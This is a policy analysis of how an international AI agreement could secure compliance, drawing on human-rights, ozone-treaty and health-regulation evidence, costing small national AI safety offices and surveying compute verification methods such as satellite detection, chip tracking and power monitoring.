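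The November chip rule will test how easily computing power moves. If Chinese developers lose most of their rented capacity abroad over the next year and can't replace it, that would suggest that a few governments can control computing power even in places with no regulator. If the capacity reappears through resellers and shell companies, host and transit states will have to join any agreement early, and they will need customs officers and company registrars to make their membership useful. Developers may also catch up in other ways, so their models' progress alone would be a poor measure of whether the rule worked.

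It is harder to predict whether countries left out at first would join later. The environmental agreements that grew from a few members are encouraging, but joining them did not mean giving up a technology that might decide a country's economic future. A better indication would be whether countries like India and Pakistan accept a modest rule written by the United States and China, such as a common form for reporting incidents. If they refuse, they are unlikely to accept foreign inspectors.

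None of this evidence bears on Mottley's claim that every affected state should help write the rules. Even if a treaty between the United States and China kept Barbados safe, Barbadians could still reasonably object that they had no say in it.

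## Whether states fail for lack of capacity or lack of will

Some states that join an AI agreement will miss its deadlines, and the other members will have to work out why. On the managerial view, most of the states that miss deadlines will have weak administrations, while on the enforcement view, most will gain from violating the agreement and have little to fear. Researchers have tested both explanations on the same data, mostly from EU law and human rights, and found support for each. It is harder to say how the two causes combine, or which one explains a particular missed deadline.

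### Studies that measure both causes

Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient. Why Member States Do Not Comply with European Law*, used more than 6,300 violations of EU law to explain why some members violate it more often than others. Politically powerful states violated it most, and small states with efficient bureaucracies violated it least. Efficiency also made a difference among the powerful states. Börzel's later book, *Why noncompliance*, adds political controversy to voting power and administrative capacity as a cause. Violations are concentrated where EU law protects citizens' rights, and the newer members in Central and Eastern Europe are not to blame for them, which counts against the expectation that the poorest members violate most.

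These counts include only violations that somebody noticed and the European Commission pursued. Kelemen and Pavone describe the Commission as reluctant to anger governments. If that reluctance makes it most lenient with powerful ones, the counts understate those governments' violations. But large countries also have more citizens and companies to complain about them, which raises their counts.

The best-known evidence for the managerial view outside the EU comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Cole (2015), in *Mind the Gap*, found that states with more effective bureaucracies complied better with the covenant's provisions on civil rights, political rights and physical safety. Cole's follow-up, *Managing to mitigate abuse*, combined several indicators into one score of bureaucratic capacity for 134 countries from 1984 to 2010. Countries with higher scores had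 better records on physical safety, whether or not they were democratic. Englehart (2009), in *State Capacity, State Failure and Human Rights*, suggests that this is because weak states can't police private individuals or their own rogue officials, so people suffer abuses that the government may never have ordered. Similarly, a government could want its AI companies to test their models but be unable to make them do it.

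Will is harder to measure than capacity. Ratifying a human rights treaty is easy, so *The Will and the Way* (Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie, 2022) measures will by whether a state lets UN bodies hear complaints from individuals and open inquiries. More than 70 percent of countries have ratified at least six of the core human rights treaties, but only about 20 percent have accepted a similar number of these procedures, according to OpenGlobalRights' *The will and the way*, a summary by the same researchers. In the paper's data, which run from 1985 to 2013, human rights improved where a state had both a capable bureaucracy and a willing government, but neither was enough alone.

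Mungiu-Pippidi and Anagnostou, in *Domestic Implementation of Human Rights Judgments in Europe*, reached a different conclusion after comparing how nine states carried out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Where the legal system and administration were strong, governments rarely managed to obstruct or ignore a judgment, even if political leaders disliked it. This is probably because judges and civil servants in such countries can act without waiting for a minister's support. Capacity can therefore constrain unwilling leaders, provided it lies partly outside their control. An AI regulator with its own budget and legal powers would be more useful than an equally skilled office that needs a minister's signature for every inspection.

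Still, some states with strong administrations fail to implement judgments. France, Germany and Sweden all have leading judgments that have been pending for more than five years, according to the European Implementation Network's *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied*. Hungary has yet to implement 71 percent of the leading judgments against it from the last ten years.

The effects of capacity and domestic institutions on compliance also change over time. *The Politics of Implementing European Court of Human Rights Judgements* (Voeten 2013), which covers nearly 1,000 leading cases, found that bureaucratic capacity made much less difference the longer a case stayed open. Stable democracy and checks on the executive slowed states down at first but made them more likely to carry out old judgments. *Are New Democracies Better Human Rights Compliers?* (Grewal and Voeten 2015) found that new democracies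 started faster than established ones and later fell behind. Their leaders had reason to act quickly, but if a leader resisted, there was sometimes nobody to press for compliance.

### Environmental, trade and security agreements

An AI agreement would regulate companies and affect national security, so evidence from human rights may not apply to it. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) reviews the research by subject. The broadest environmental study asked experts to rate compliance with about thirty sets of rules on a five-point scale. Compliance tended to rise after major turning points even though the obligations had often become deeper, which is evidence against Downs and colleagues. But compliance was lower in agreements that gave members different duties, which counts against the managerial view. Both results are uncertain because it isn't clear what evidence the experts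 relied on. The second may also arise because negotiators grant lighter duties where they already expect poor compliance.

Trade fits the enforcement view better. Governments that could retaliate, or shift world prices in their favour, were more likely to break the rules openly and let others complain, while weaker governments more often used the exceptions the rules allow. But *Domestic Capacity and the Implementation Gap in Regional Trade Agreements* attributes the many unimplemented promises in regional trade deals to weak rule of law and poor infrastructure.

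Military alliances seem to fail for reasons largely unrelated to administrative capacity. About 34 percent of alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Violation was more than twice as likely after a large change in a member's power, political institutions or other alliances. A sudden lead in AI would be a large change in power.

The closest security precedent for an AI agreement is probably UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups by passing laws and controlling exports. *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* found that states had implemented fewer than half of its obligations. Reluctance to spend money on implementation could explain much of the gap, but outright opposition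 to the goal can't, because few governments want terrorists to have such weapons.

### When states choose their treaties

States mostly join treaties they expect to keep, as Downs and colleagues argued, and this distorts any comparison of members with non-members. Cole corrected for this with a common two-stage model, which first estimates which states ratify and then estimates compliance while allowing for that choice. The model works well only if it includes something that affects ratification but has no separate effect on compliance, and such factors are rare. Simmons criticises an earlier human rights study that used democracy, wealth and membership of international organisations for this purpose, since all three could plainly affect human rights directly.

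An outside shock can better separate will from capacity. Between 2002 and 2006, the United States pressed countries to promise not to hand over Americans to the International Criminal Court, sometimes by threatening to cut military aid. For states that had already joined the court, the promise conflicted with their treaty duties. Judith Kelley found that members with a strong commitment to the rule of law tended to refuse. Of the four she studied closely, Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused and Botswana gave in. Refusing to sign takes no inspectors or laboratories, so the case comes close to isolating will. For the same reason, it can't show how much will achieves when a duty is expensive to carry out.

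Researchers can also study rules that states did not pick one by one. EU law binds all members, Resolution 1540 binds every member of the UN, and a state that has accepted the human rights court can't choose which judgments it receives. But some states receive judgments that are harder to carry out, so Grewal and Voeten matched judgments against new democracies with similar ones against old democracies. Matching makes the comparison much fairer, though it only corrects for differences the researchers can measure.

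### When governments choose their capacity

Governments partly choose their capacity, as Downs pointed out. If an AI office misses deadlines because it has no staff, the government may have left it unstaffed because it was unwilling to comply. Studies like Cole's partly avoid this problem by measuring the capacity of the whole bureaucracy, which no government would run down to escape one treaty. But such a broad measure can't detect a government that neglects a single office, as India did with its air safety inspectors.

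Another approach, called two-way fixed effects, compares each country with itself over time and removes changes that affect all countries in a given year. This takes out lasting national differences, such as history or legal tradition, that could produce both a good bureaucracy and a good human rights record. When Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie tried it, their main result disappeared. They defend their original method because they wanted to explain average differences between countries, and because fixed effects can introduce errors when the data cover few years. Those defences are reasonable, but members of an AI agreement would want to know whether a particular country will improve once it has staff, and a comparison between countries can't show that.

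Voeten's result on timing is more useful here. A government may have inherited its current staffing, but after five budgets it is largely responsible for it. Another possible explanation is that efficient states clear their easy cases first, leaving only politically difficult ones. Capacity would then seem to matter less over time even if no government's motives had changed. Either way, a staff shortage is a weaker excuse for a failure that has lasted years than for a recent one.

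### A test for a missed deadline

Members can't use averages from these studies to decide what to do about one country. They can learn more by changing that country's situation and watching how its government responds. The table lists five things to look for.

| What members look at | Suggests lack of capacity | Suggests lack of will | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An offer of free testers | The state accepts and gives them access | It refuses or keeps them waiting | It may fear spying |
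| The missed deadline | The state reports it unasked | It stays silent until asked | Nobody may be following the deadline |
| The months after staff arrive | Test reports start to come in | Nothing changes | Staff may lack legal powers |
| Similar work that brings in money | It is just as slow | It is much faster | A better ministry may handle it |
| The pattern of missing tests | Gaps appear everywhere | Gaps appear before valuable releases | Valuable models may be harder to test |

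When a state fails to report, it is particularly hard to tell whether it lacks capacity or will. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting and Rights*, found that whether states report under the UN torture convention depends on their commitment to human rights, their institutional capacity and the habits of neighbouring countries. A one-line admission takes less capacity than a full report, so whether a state makes one would be a slightly better sign of will.

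Marova and Sennia are two invented states. Each is a middle-income country with one large data centre, where a local company has trained a frontier model. Each owed the secretariat an independent test report by 1 March. Neither sent one, and both now say they have no qualified testers. The secretariat offers each state two testers, free of charge, from a country that its government accepts as neutral.

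Marova wrote in February that its report would be late. Its cabinet takes five weeks to approve an order giving the testers access to the model. The company's lawyers object to some of the tests, but a complete report arrives in September.

Sennia says nothing until the secretariat asks. It accepts the testers but keeps them waiting four months for visas. By September, no report has arrived and the company has released its model. Sennia's visa office may be slow, so the secretariat checks how long the foreign engineers who installed the company's chips waited for their visas, and finds that it was nine days. The same office handled both sets of applications, so a general lack of capacity can't explain the difference.

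### How often the test would be wrong

Some made-up percentages show how much doubt would remain, even if members looked only at the first three signs. Suppose that half of the states that miss a deadline are unable to comply and half are unwilling. Half of the unable states admit the failure unasked, compared with a fifth of the unwilling ones. Help is accepted by 80 percent of the unable states and 40 percent of the unwilling ones. Of those that accept, three quarters of the unable states and a quarter of the unwilling ones then deliver a report. Assume that, within each group, admitting the failure is unrelated to accepting help or delivering a report.

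Marova admitted the failure, accepted help and delivered. Among unable states, 30 percent would do the same (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75), compared with only 2 percent of unwilling ones (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25). The chance that Marova is unwilling is therefore 2/32, or about 6 percent. Sennia stayed silent, accepted help and delivered nothing. Among unable states, 10 percent would do this, compared with 24 percent of unwilling ones, so the chance that Sennia is unwilling is 24/34, or about 71 percent. Including the visa records would raise that figure.

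The estimate depends as much on the starting assumption as on the signs. If only one in ten states that miss a deadline is unwilling, the chance that Sennia is unwilling, given the same behaviour, is just 21 percent. Members would need to know roughly how common bad faith is for each duty before they could interpret any single case.

They would also have to decide how much evidence to demand before imposing a penalty. With the original half-and-half assumption, three possible rules give these errors:

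| Members penalise a state if | Unable states penalised | Unwilling states excused |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed silent and refused help | 10% | 52% |
| It stayed silent and delivered nothing, with or without help | 20% | 28% |
| It refused help, or stayed silent and delivered nothing | 30% | 16% |

Real errors would probably be larger because governments would learn what the secretariat looks for. An unwilling government would admit its failure, welcome the testers and then delay them. This is a reason to give more weight to whether reports arrive than to how cooperative a government seems. Many states would also fit neither group. Stafford names political opposition, practical difficulty and missing government machinery as barriers to carrying out European human rights judgments, and notes that all three can apply at once. For example, a health minister might want the tests while the finance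 minister blocks the money for them.

Penalising a state that can't comply doesn't produce the missing report, and it may drive the state out of the agreement. Excusing a state that won't comply leaves a model untested and can encourage other states to break the rules. Kaplow (2014), writing about nuclear non-proliferation, argues that governments use an agreement's track record to judge how well it will work in future. If Sennia's excuse succeeds, a neighbour that was complying may conclude that the agreement won't work.

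If both mistakes are equally harmful, the last rule in the table is the best of the three, and it misjudges 23 percent of states. The test hardly affects the decision when one mistake is far worse than the other. Suppose excusing an unwilling state does ten times as much harm as penalising an unable one, as it might when an untested model could help someone make a biological weapon. Members should then spare only states that behave exactly like Marova, although this would penalise 70 percent of the unable ones. If penalising an unable state does ten times as much harm instead, as it might when a country with no developers submits a form late, members should penalise nobody.

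Members shouldn't wait to find out why testing is delayed for the most dangerous models. They could apply the market ban on untested models at once and use the following months to decide whether the government also deserves a penalty. Marova's company would lose half a year of foreign sales even though its government had acted honestly, which would give the company a good reason to lobby for more testers.

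## Whether technical and financial assistance raises compliance

In the Montreal Protocol's first years, about half of its members failed to report their CFC use properly. The others responded with money, staff and extra time, and nearly every member now reports each year. This is the best evidence for the managerial view that assistance raises compliance, although members also faced trade restrictions and could buy cheap substitutes for many of the banned chemicals.

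The International Health Regulations, the global rules on disease outbreaks, are a harder case. They required every country to improve its health services but created no fund to pay for the improvements. Some of the countries that scored best for preparedness then handled Covid-19 badly.

### How the ozone agreement pays for compliance

The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries a later timetable if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and similar chemicals per person each year. Rich members had to stop using CFCs by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. By then, companies in rich countries had paid to develop the substitutes. Members later set similar staggered timetables for HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs and harm the ozone layer less. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 did the same for HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer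 but warm the climate.

Since 1991, rich members have also paid into the Multilateral Fund, roughly in proportion to their UN dues. Seven developing and seven rich countries sit on the committee that approves spending. In 2025 it included Lesotho, Togo and China as well as Japan and the United States, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). If the committee has to vote, a proposal needs a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set the terms alone.

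To get money, a government writes a plan with one of four international agencies, such as the World Bank. The Fund's staff check the costs, and the committee approves the plan and releases the money in instalments. Before each new instalment, the government has to report what it did with the last one. A country that uses few HFCs can get between $135,000 and $360,000 for its first 10 percent cut, but it has to promise to make the cut without asking for more.

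The Fund pays only the extra cost of complying. For a factory that makes household refrigerators, it generally pays at most $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs the factory stops using. Factories built after a cut-off date, 2020 for most developing countries and 2024 for the rest, get nothing. The cut-off prevents a company from building a factory that uses HFCs and then collecting money to convert it, which partly answers Downs's worry that aid rewards violators. An AI fund could similarly refuse to pay for inspectors at data centres that a government approved after signing the agreement, since the government could have charged the developer for the inspectors.

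Members had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025, and the committee had approved $4.49 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 the money had supported 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Most of it went where the chemicals were, with Asia and the Pacific receiving 61 percent of the approved funds and Africa 10 percent, according to UNEP's regional totals.

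Some of the smallest grants may have improved reporting the most. The Fund helps pay for a national ozone office in nearly every developing country, with a minimum of about $60,000 a year. When a fire wrecked one office's building, the Fund paid to get the office working again. These offices give ministries staff who are responsible for answering the secretariat's letters. The staff also collect import figures, issue licences and organise training for customs officers. They belong to regional networks run by UNEP, whose whole compliance assistance programme cost about $12 million in 2025.

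### Violators and non-members

A member that misses a target has to explain itself to an Implementation Committee of ten countries, two from each region. Other members or the secretariat can raise a case, and some governments report themselves. The committee usually negotiates a plan with yearly limits. If that fails, the full meeting of members can issue a warning or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade the chemicals with other members.

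Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it announced that it could not end CFC production on time. The other members gave it more time and supported its request for aid, but they also restricted its CFC exports over its objections. Donors later paid Russian producers to close, and production ended in 2000. Since members used money and trade restrictions together, the case supports the combined view better than it supports either rival view.

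The committee depends on members trusting it. In July 2026 they could not agree who should take an Eastern European seat. According to UNEP, a vote on the seat would mark the first time in the protocol's history that members had failed to reach consensus.

The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose most of its suppliers as well as its customers. It could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the same limits as members.

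### How much of the success was due to aid

The projects that the Fund had approved by mid-2025 were meant to eliminate 488,766 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much damage each chemical does. UNEP reports that the projects had already eliminated 498,605 tonnes. Developing countries are also ahead of schedule on HCFCs, according to the campaign group EIA (2025). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) finds that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets. But the first target for most developing countries was only a freeze, so meeting it is the sort of easy compliance that Downs and colleagues warned about.

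These figures also rely largely on what governments report. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had risen by about 25 percent since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Matt Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China. The Fund had paid China to close its CFC industry, and China had reported doing so. After the findings came out, the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply.

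Aid had neither prevented nor uncovered the cheating. The Multilateral Fund has since set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to monitor the air in more regions.

The Fund's clearest success was getting large developing countries to join. China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, stayed out until rich members agreed in 1990 to create the Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both could have built large CFC industries for their own markets, so a ban on trade with members would have threatened them less than it would a small exporter.

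The trade limits seem to have been enough for other economies. South Korea, which exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992 and has not asked the Fund for help, although it counts as a developing country under the treaty. Taiwan could not join but followed the rich countries' timetable, largely to protect its exports.

The price of substitutes mattered in every country, but more for some products than others. UNEP's totals work out to about $3.35 per weighted kilogram for aerosols, $6.46 for foams and $11.62 for refrigeration. Aerosol makers could often switch to cheap hydrocarbon gases, and many would probably have done so without a grant. Refrigerator makers needed new equipment and repair technicians needed training, so aid probably made more difference there. Still, $4.5 billion over 35 years is a small price for phasing out a whole class of chemicals, and it would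 have been much higher without good substitutes.

The Kigali Amendment is a partial test of aid without trade restrictions, because its ban on trade with non-members does not begin until 2033. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026) reports that 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members have already ratified it. Aid is one likely reason, since developing countries must ratify to get most of the funding for reducing HFCs. But governments may also be anticipating the trade ban, and many of their companies expect to sell HFC-free equipment.

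No study can cleanly separate the effects of aid, trade limits and substitutes, because nearly every country faced all three. The case for aid is strongest on reporting, because a trade ban can give a government a reason to count its chemicals and a substitute can leave it fewer to count, but neither provides staff to count them.

This suggests that assistance may help states comply with incident reporting under an AI agreement, but is less likely to help them comply with limits on frontier models. Manufacturers could stop using CFCs and still sell refrigerators that worked just as well, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model has no equivalent product to sell. Aid on the scale of the ozone fund would not cover that loss.

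### A deadline without a fund

The World Health Assembly adopted the current International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, in 2005. Each state must be able to detect and assess outbreaks, and to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. This takes laboratories, trained staff, a system for collecting reports from clinics, and health checks at ports and airports. The regulations gave states until June 2012 to build these "core capacities".

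Only 42 states, about a fifth, told the WHO that they had met the deadline. Most of the others took a two-year extension. In 2014, 64 states said they were ready, 81 asked for another two years, and 48 had not told the WHO what they intended to do.

Under the regulations, members were to help one another "to the extent possible", but nobody owed any country a specific sum. The deadline was also the same whether or not help had arrived. The World Trade Organization's 2013 agreement on customs procedures avoids this by letting poor members make some duties conditional on receiving assistance.

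Until 2014, the WHO relied on governments to assess themselves. That year's Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people, showed that these assessments revealed little. Since 2016, countries have been able to volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign experts and national officials together score about fifty indicators from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity the country can sustain). About a hundred countries had completed one by the time Covid-19 appeared. Feng-Jen Tsai and Rebecca Katz (2018) found that the joint evaluations generally gave lower scores than governments had given themselves.

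Many governments were not ready for a new infectious disease, even by their own account. Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, Nirmal Kandel and colleagues (2020) analysed the self-assessments of 182 countries and placed 57 percent in the top two of five readiness levels and 18 percent in the bottom two.

Funding was slow to follow the evaluations. After Ebola, the United States promised $1 billion over five years, mainly to 17 countries. In 2022, governments and foundations set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank, which awarded $885 million for projects in 75 countries in its first two rounds. The World Bank and the WHO had estimated that poorer countries and international bodies needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding, so the two rounds covered about a month of the shortfall.

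### Capacity on paper and results in the pandemic

Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between countries' evaluation scores and how quickly they detected Covid-19 or how many people died in the first months. They also found none for the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking by American researchers and the Economist's research arm. The index had ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in 2019, and both later had very high death tolls.

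These comparisons are less damning than they look. A country with good laboratories finds more cases and records more of its deaths, so it can look worse than a country that barely tests. Rich countries also have older populations, and old people were far more likely to die of Covid-19.

Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for such problems in 177 countries by estimating total infections, including unrecorded ones, and adjusting death rates for age. Neither kind of preparedness score had a meaningful link with the results, but trust did, perhaps because even an excellent plan achieves little if people don't follow the health ministry's advice. If the link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40 percent of infections.

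Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared countries' Global Health Security Index scores with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, adjusted for under-reporting and age. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, although the United States was still a striking exception. So the scores probably measure something useful, but they are a poor guide to how well any one country will perform in a crisis.

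Aid intended for polio helped Nigeria, a poor country, stop an Ebola outbreak. In July 2014, a traveller brought the virus to Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa. Officials responded with staff and an emergency centre that they had developed, with donors' help, to fight polio, and they contained the outbreak at 20 cases and eight deaths. The aid worked against Ebola, probably because the staff were used to tracing cases every week.

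States that are able to report a problem can also become less willing to do so after a prompt report leads to penalties. South African scientists identified the Omicron variant in November 2021, and their government reported it within days. Dozens of countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they would be better off reporting late, however good their laboratories are. If members reacted to an AI incident report by cutting off the country that sent it, training more people to write reports would not do much to raise compliance.

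Some health researchers now measure performance directly. Under the "7-1-7" target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more day, and complete its early response within another seven. Aaron Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 outbreaks in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, and found that only 27 percent met all three limits. A health ministry can use the time taken at each step to find the slowest one, which it can't do with a score for having a surveillance system.

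An AI secretariat could do the same with exercises. It might send a national office a realistic report of an invented incident, such as a model helping someone break into a hospital's computers, and record how long the office takes to recognise the problem, alert the hospital and notify other members. Counting the incidents a country reports would be misleading, as counting Covid cases would, because a newly trained office should report more incidents.

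### What AI assistance pays for

A country can have plenty of the skills, data and computing power needed to use AI and still have almost no capacity to regulate it. For example, a farming ministry might run its own AI advice service but have nobody who can demand a test report from the company that made the model.

The UN's scientific panel says in its November 2026 brief on capacity-building that countries need the ability to evaluate and govern AI systems as well as chips and training, according to UNIN's summary. The brief recommends that countries work with native speakers to build sets of test questions in their own languages. According to Xinhua, the panel found that data and the rules for managing it are the part of AI capacity that countries can reuse most, but currently attract the least investment.

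Local test questions are a good place to start because they help with both kinds of capacity. A health ministry can use the same questions to choose between two models and to show a developer that its model gives dangerous advice in Wolof. They are also cheap compared with chips. But they mostly show how a model behaves in ordinary use, and an official would need different tests to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

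The aid on offer is mostly for using AI. The largest proposal is the Global Fund that Guterres called for in a February 2026 speech, with a target of $3 billion. In the speech, published by the United Nations, he said the fund would build basic capacity in developing countries, and he listed skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", but not regulators. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported in July that he would soon present recommendations for the fund. In late November, allAfrica still described it as a proposal.

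| Scheme | What it would provide | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | Skills, data and computing power | Using AI | Proposed, with a $3 billion target |
| Regional chip pools | Shared access to AI chips | Using AI | Suggested at Bridgetown in November 2026 |
| UN network on capacity-building | Exchange of expertise between national centres | Mostly using AI | Over 20 countries had nominated centres by July 2026 |
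| African Union assistance | Help with drafting national AI strategies | Both, on paper | 22 states had begun drafting by April 2025 |

The African Union's help comes closest to regulation. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits it with enabling 22 states to begin drafting strategies in line with the continental strategy. A strategy can commit a government to creating a regulator, but it doesn't fund the regulator's staff. Under the early health regulations, many governments likewise had plans for outbreaks but few people to carry them out.

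The chip pools could support regulation if their members reserved some computing time for public testers. Otherwise they would mainly increase the use of AI and the number of things that might go wrong. The Next Web (2026) reports the panel's warning that poorer nations may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on. Spending $3 billion on access alone would make that problem worse.

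### What a small AI safety office would cost

Published budgets vary widely. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, has about £66 million a year. Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. The minimum for an ozone office is far lower, at $60,000, which pays for little more than one official and some help.

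A user state needs people who can receive incident warnings, investigate local incidents, check models in local languages and tell the secretariat what they find. It doesn't need to repeat British tests. The budget below is an illustration for a lower-income country and uses assumed local salaries.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Director and lawyer | $100,000 |
| Two engineers | $140,000 |
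| Incident officer | $40,000 |
| Access to models and rented computing | $50,000 |
| Training and travel | $50,000 |
| Premises, translation and administration | $40,000 |
| Total | $420,000 |

That is seven times the minimum for an ozone office and about 6 percent of Canada's budget. The engineers' pay is the least certain figure, because anyone good enough to test a model could earn much more at a company. Doubling all the office's salaries would bring the total to $700,000. Several small states could instead share engineers while each keeps its own lawyer and incident officer, since a foreign engineer can run a test but can't order a local company to hand over its records.

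Offices in 100 countries, at $420,000 a year each, would cost $42 million a year. Ten years of this would take 14 percent of the Global Fund's $3 billion target, leaving the rest for chips, data and training. A host state would need a budget closer to Canada's $7 million, because its officials would have to judge tests of frontier models. It could recover the money from developers, for whom this amount is small compared with the cost of a large data centre.

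Paying for the offices year after year may be harder than paying to open them. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has had unusually reliable donors, and its three-year budget rose from $160 million at the start to $965 million for 2024–2026. An expert panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026). But EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that members agreed on $695 million in November, a little over half of the lower estimate. Unspent money may cover part of the difference, since the Fund had $594 million available in May 2025.

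An AI office that lost nearly half its budget would probably lose its engineers first, because they could most easily find other work. Donors could reduce this risk by committing several years' salaries in advance, and by paying for chips only after the staff who will regulate their use have been hired. They could release later instalments when an office completed an incident exercise, and offer extra training to an office that tried and failed. Unlike compensation payments, which can leave a donor better off with a weak ministry, this arrangement would not pay donors when an office failed.

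## Verifying compliance where a state has no AI regulator

A company can build a large data centre in about a year, and most governments would need longer to hire and train people who could inspect it. In the meantime, somebody else has to check whether the site complies with an AI agreement. Outsiders can already find most large sites, and they can count the chips if the government lets them in, but they can't yet reliably confirm what the chips are computing.

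### Finding sites and counting chips

Verifying frontier AI involves finding large computing sites, accounting for chips, checking what the chips do, and evaluating the resulting models. Success at one task doesn't make up for failure at another. For example, even a flawless test of a declared model gives no information about a model the developer hasn't declared.

Analysts find data centres mainly by looking for cooling equipment in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site uses the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. That limit comes from a single analysis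 of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records help identify data centres, which use nearly as much power at night as during the day. But the power company has to hand over the records, and steady demand doesn't prove that a site is a data centre, because cryptocurrency mines have it too. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, some as large as 500 megawatts.

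In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips. Using public sources, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It has linked only 15 percent of them to a specific site, but it looked only for the largest sites.

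To account for chips at a known site, inspectors get the operator's inventory in advance, compare it with sales and shipping records, and check the serial numbers of a random sample. They also need to confirm that the equipment works. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly included deceiving inspectors on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

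*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes two cheaper checks. In the first, an authority picks chips at random and asks the owner to send them in within a day or two, which shows that they were still in the country. The second measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server. Advanced chips can sign their answers with a secret key, and signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signed answer comes back within ten milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

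Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software for these timing checks and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method can't track a chip in a crate or warehouse, and it depends on the key staying secret.

### Checking computations and models

Measuring the electricity a chip uses can help show whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model, which counting chips doesn't reveal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this by clamping a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson first fitted the detection software to the current drawn while the chip was idle or running a finished model, the uses the operator had declared. The software then flagged any current that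 didn't fit those uses, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That is an impressive result for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate a site with 40,000 chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would therefore have to combine readings or measure whole racks. They would also have to supervise the first recording, because the monitor's accuracy depends on how well that recording represents permitted work. When Kimpson left out one kind of declared work, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, which an inspector would notice. But if an operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss training without any sign of a problem.

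Other methods check the operator's account of what it ran. Inspectors can add up the chip hours in the operator's log and check whether the unexplained hours are enough to hide a forbidden training run. They can also rerun a few of the declared computations, ideally in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak secrets, and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to attach a device to each chip.

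*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent layers of evidence. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use external devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They may be least useful at a site that rents out computing power, since the local staff who run the site may not know what a customer abroad is training.

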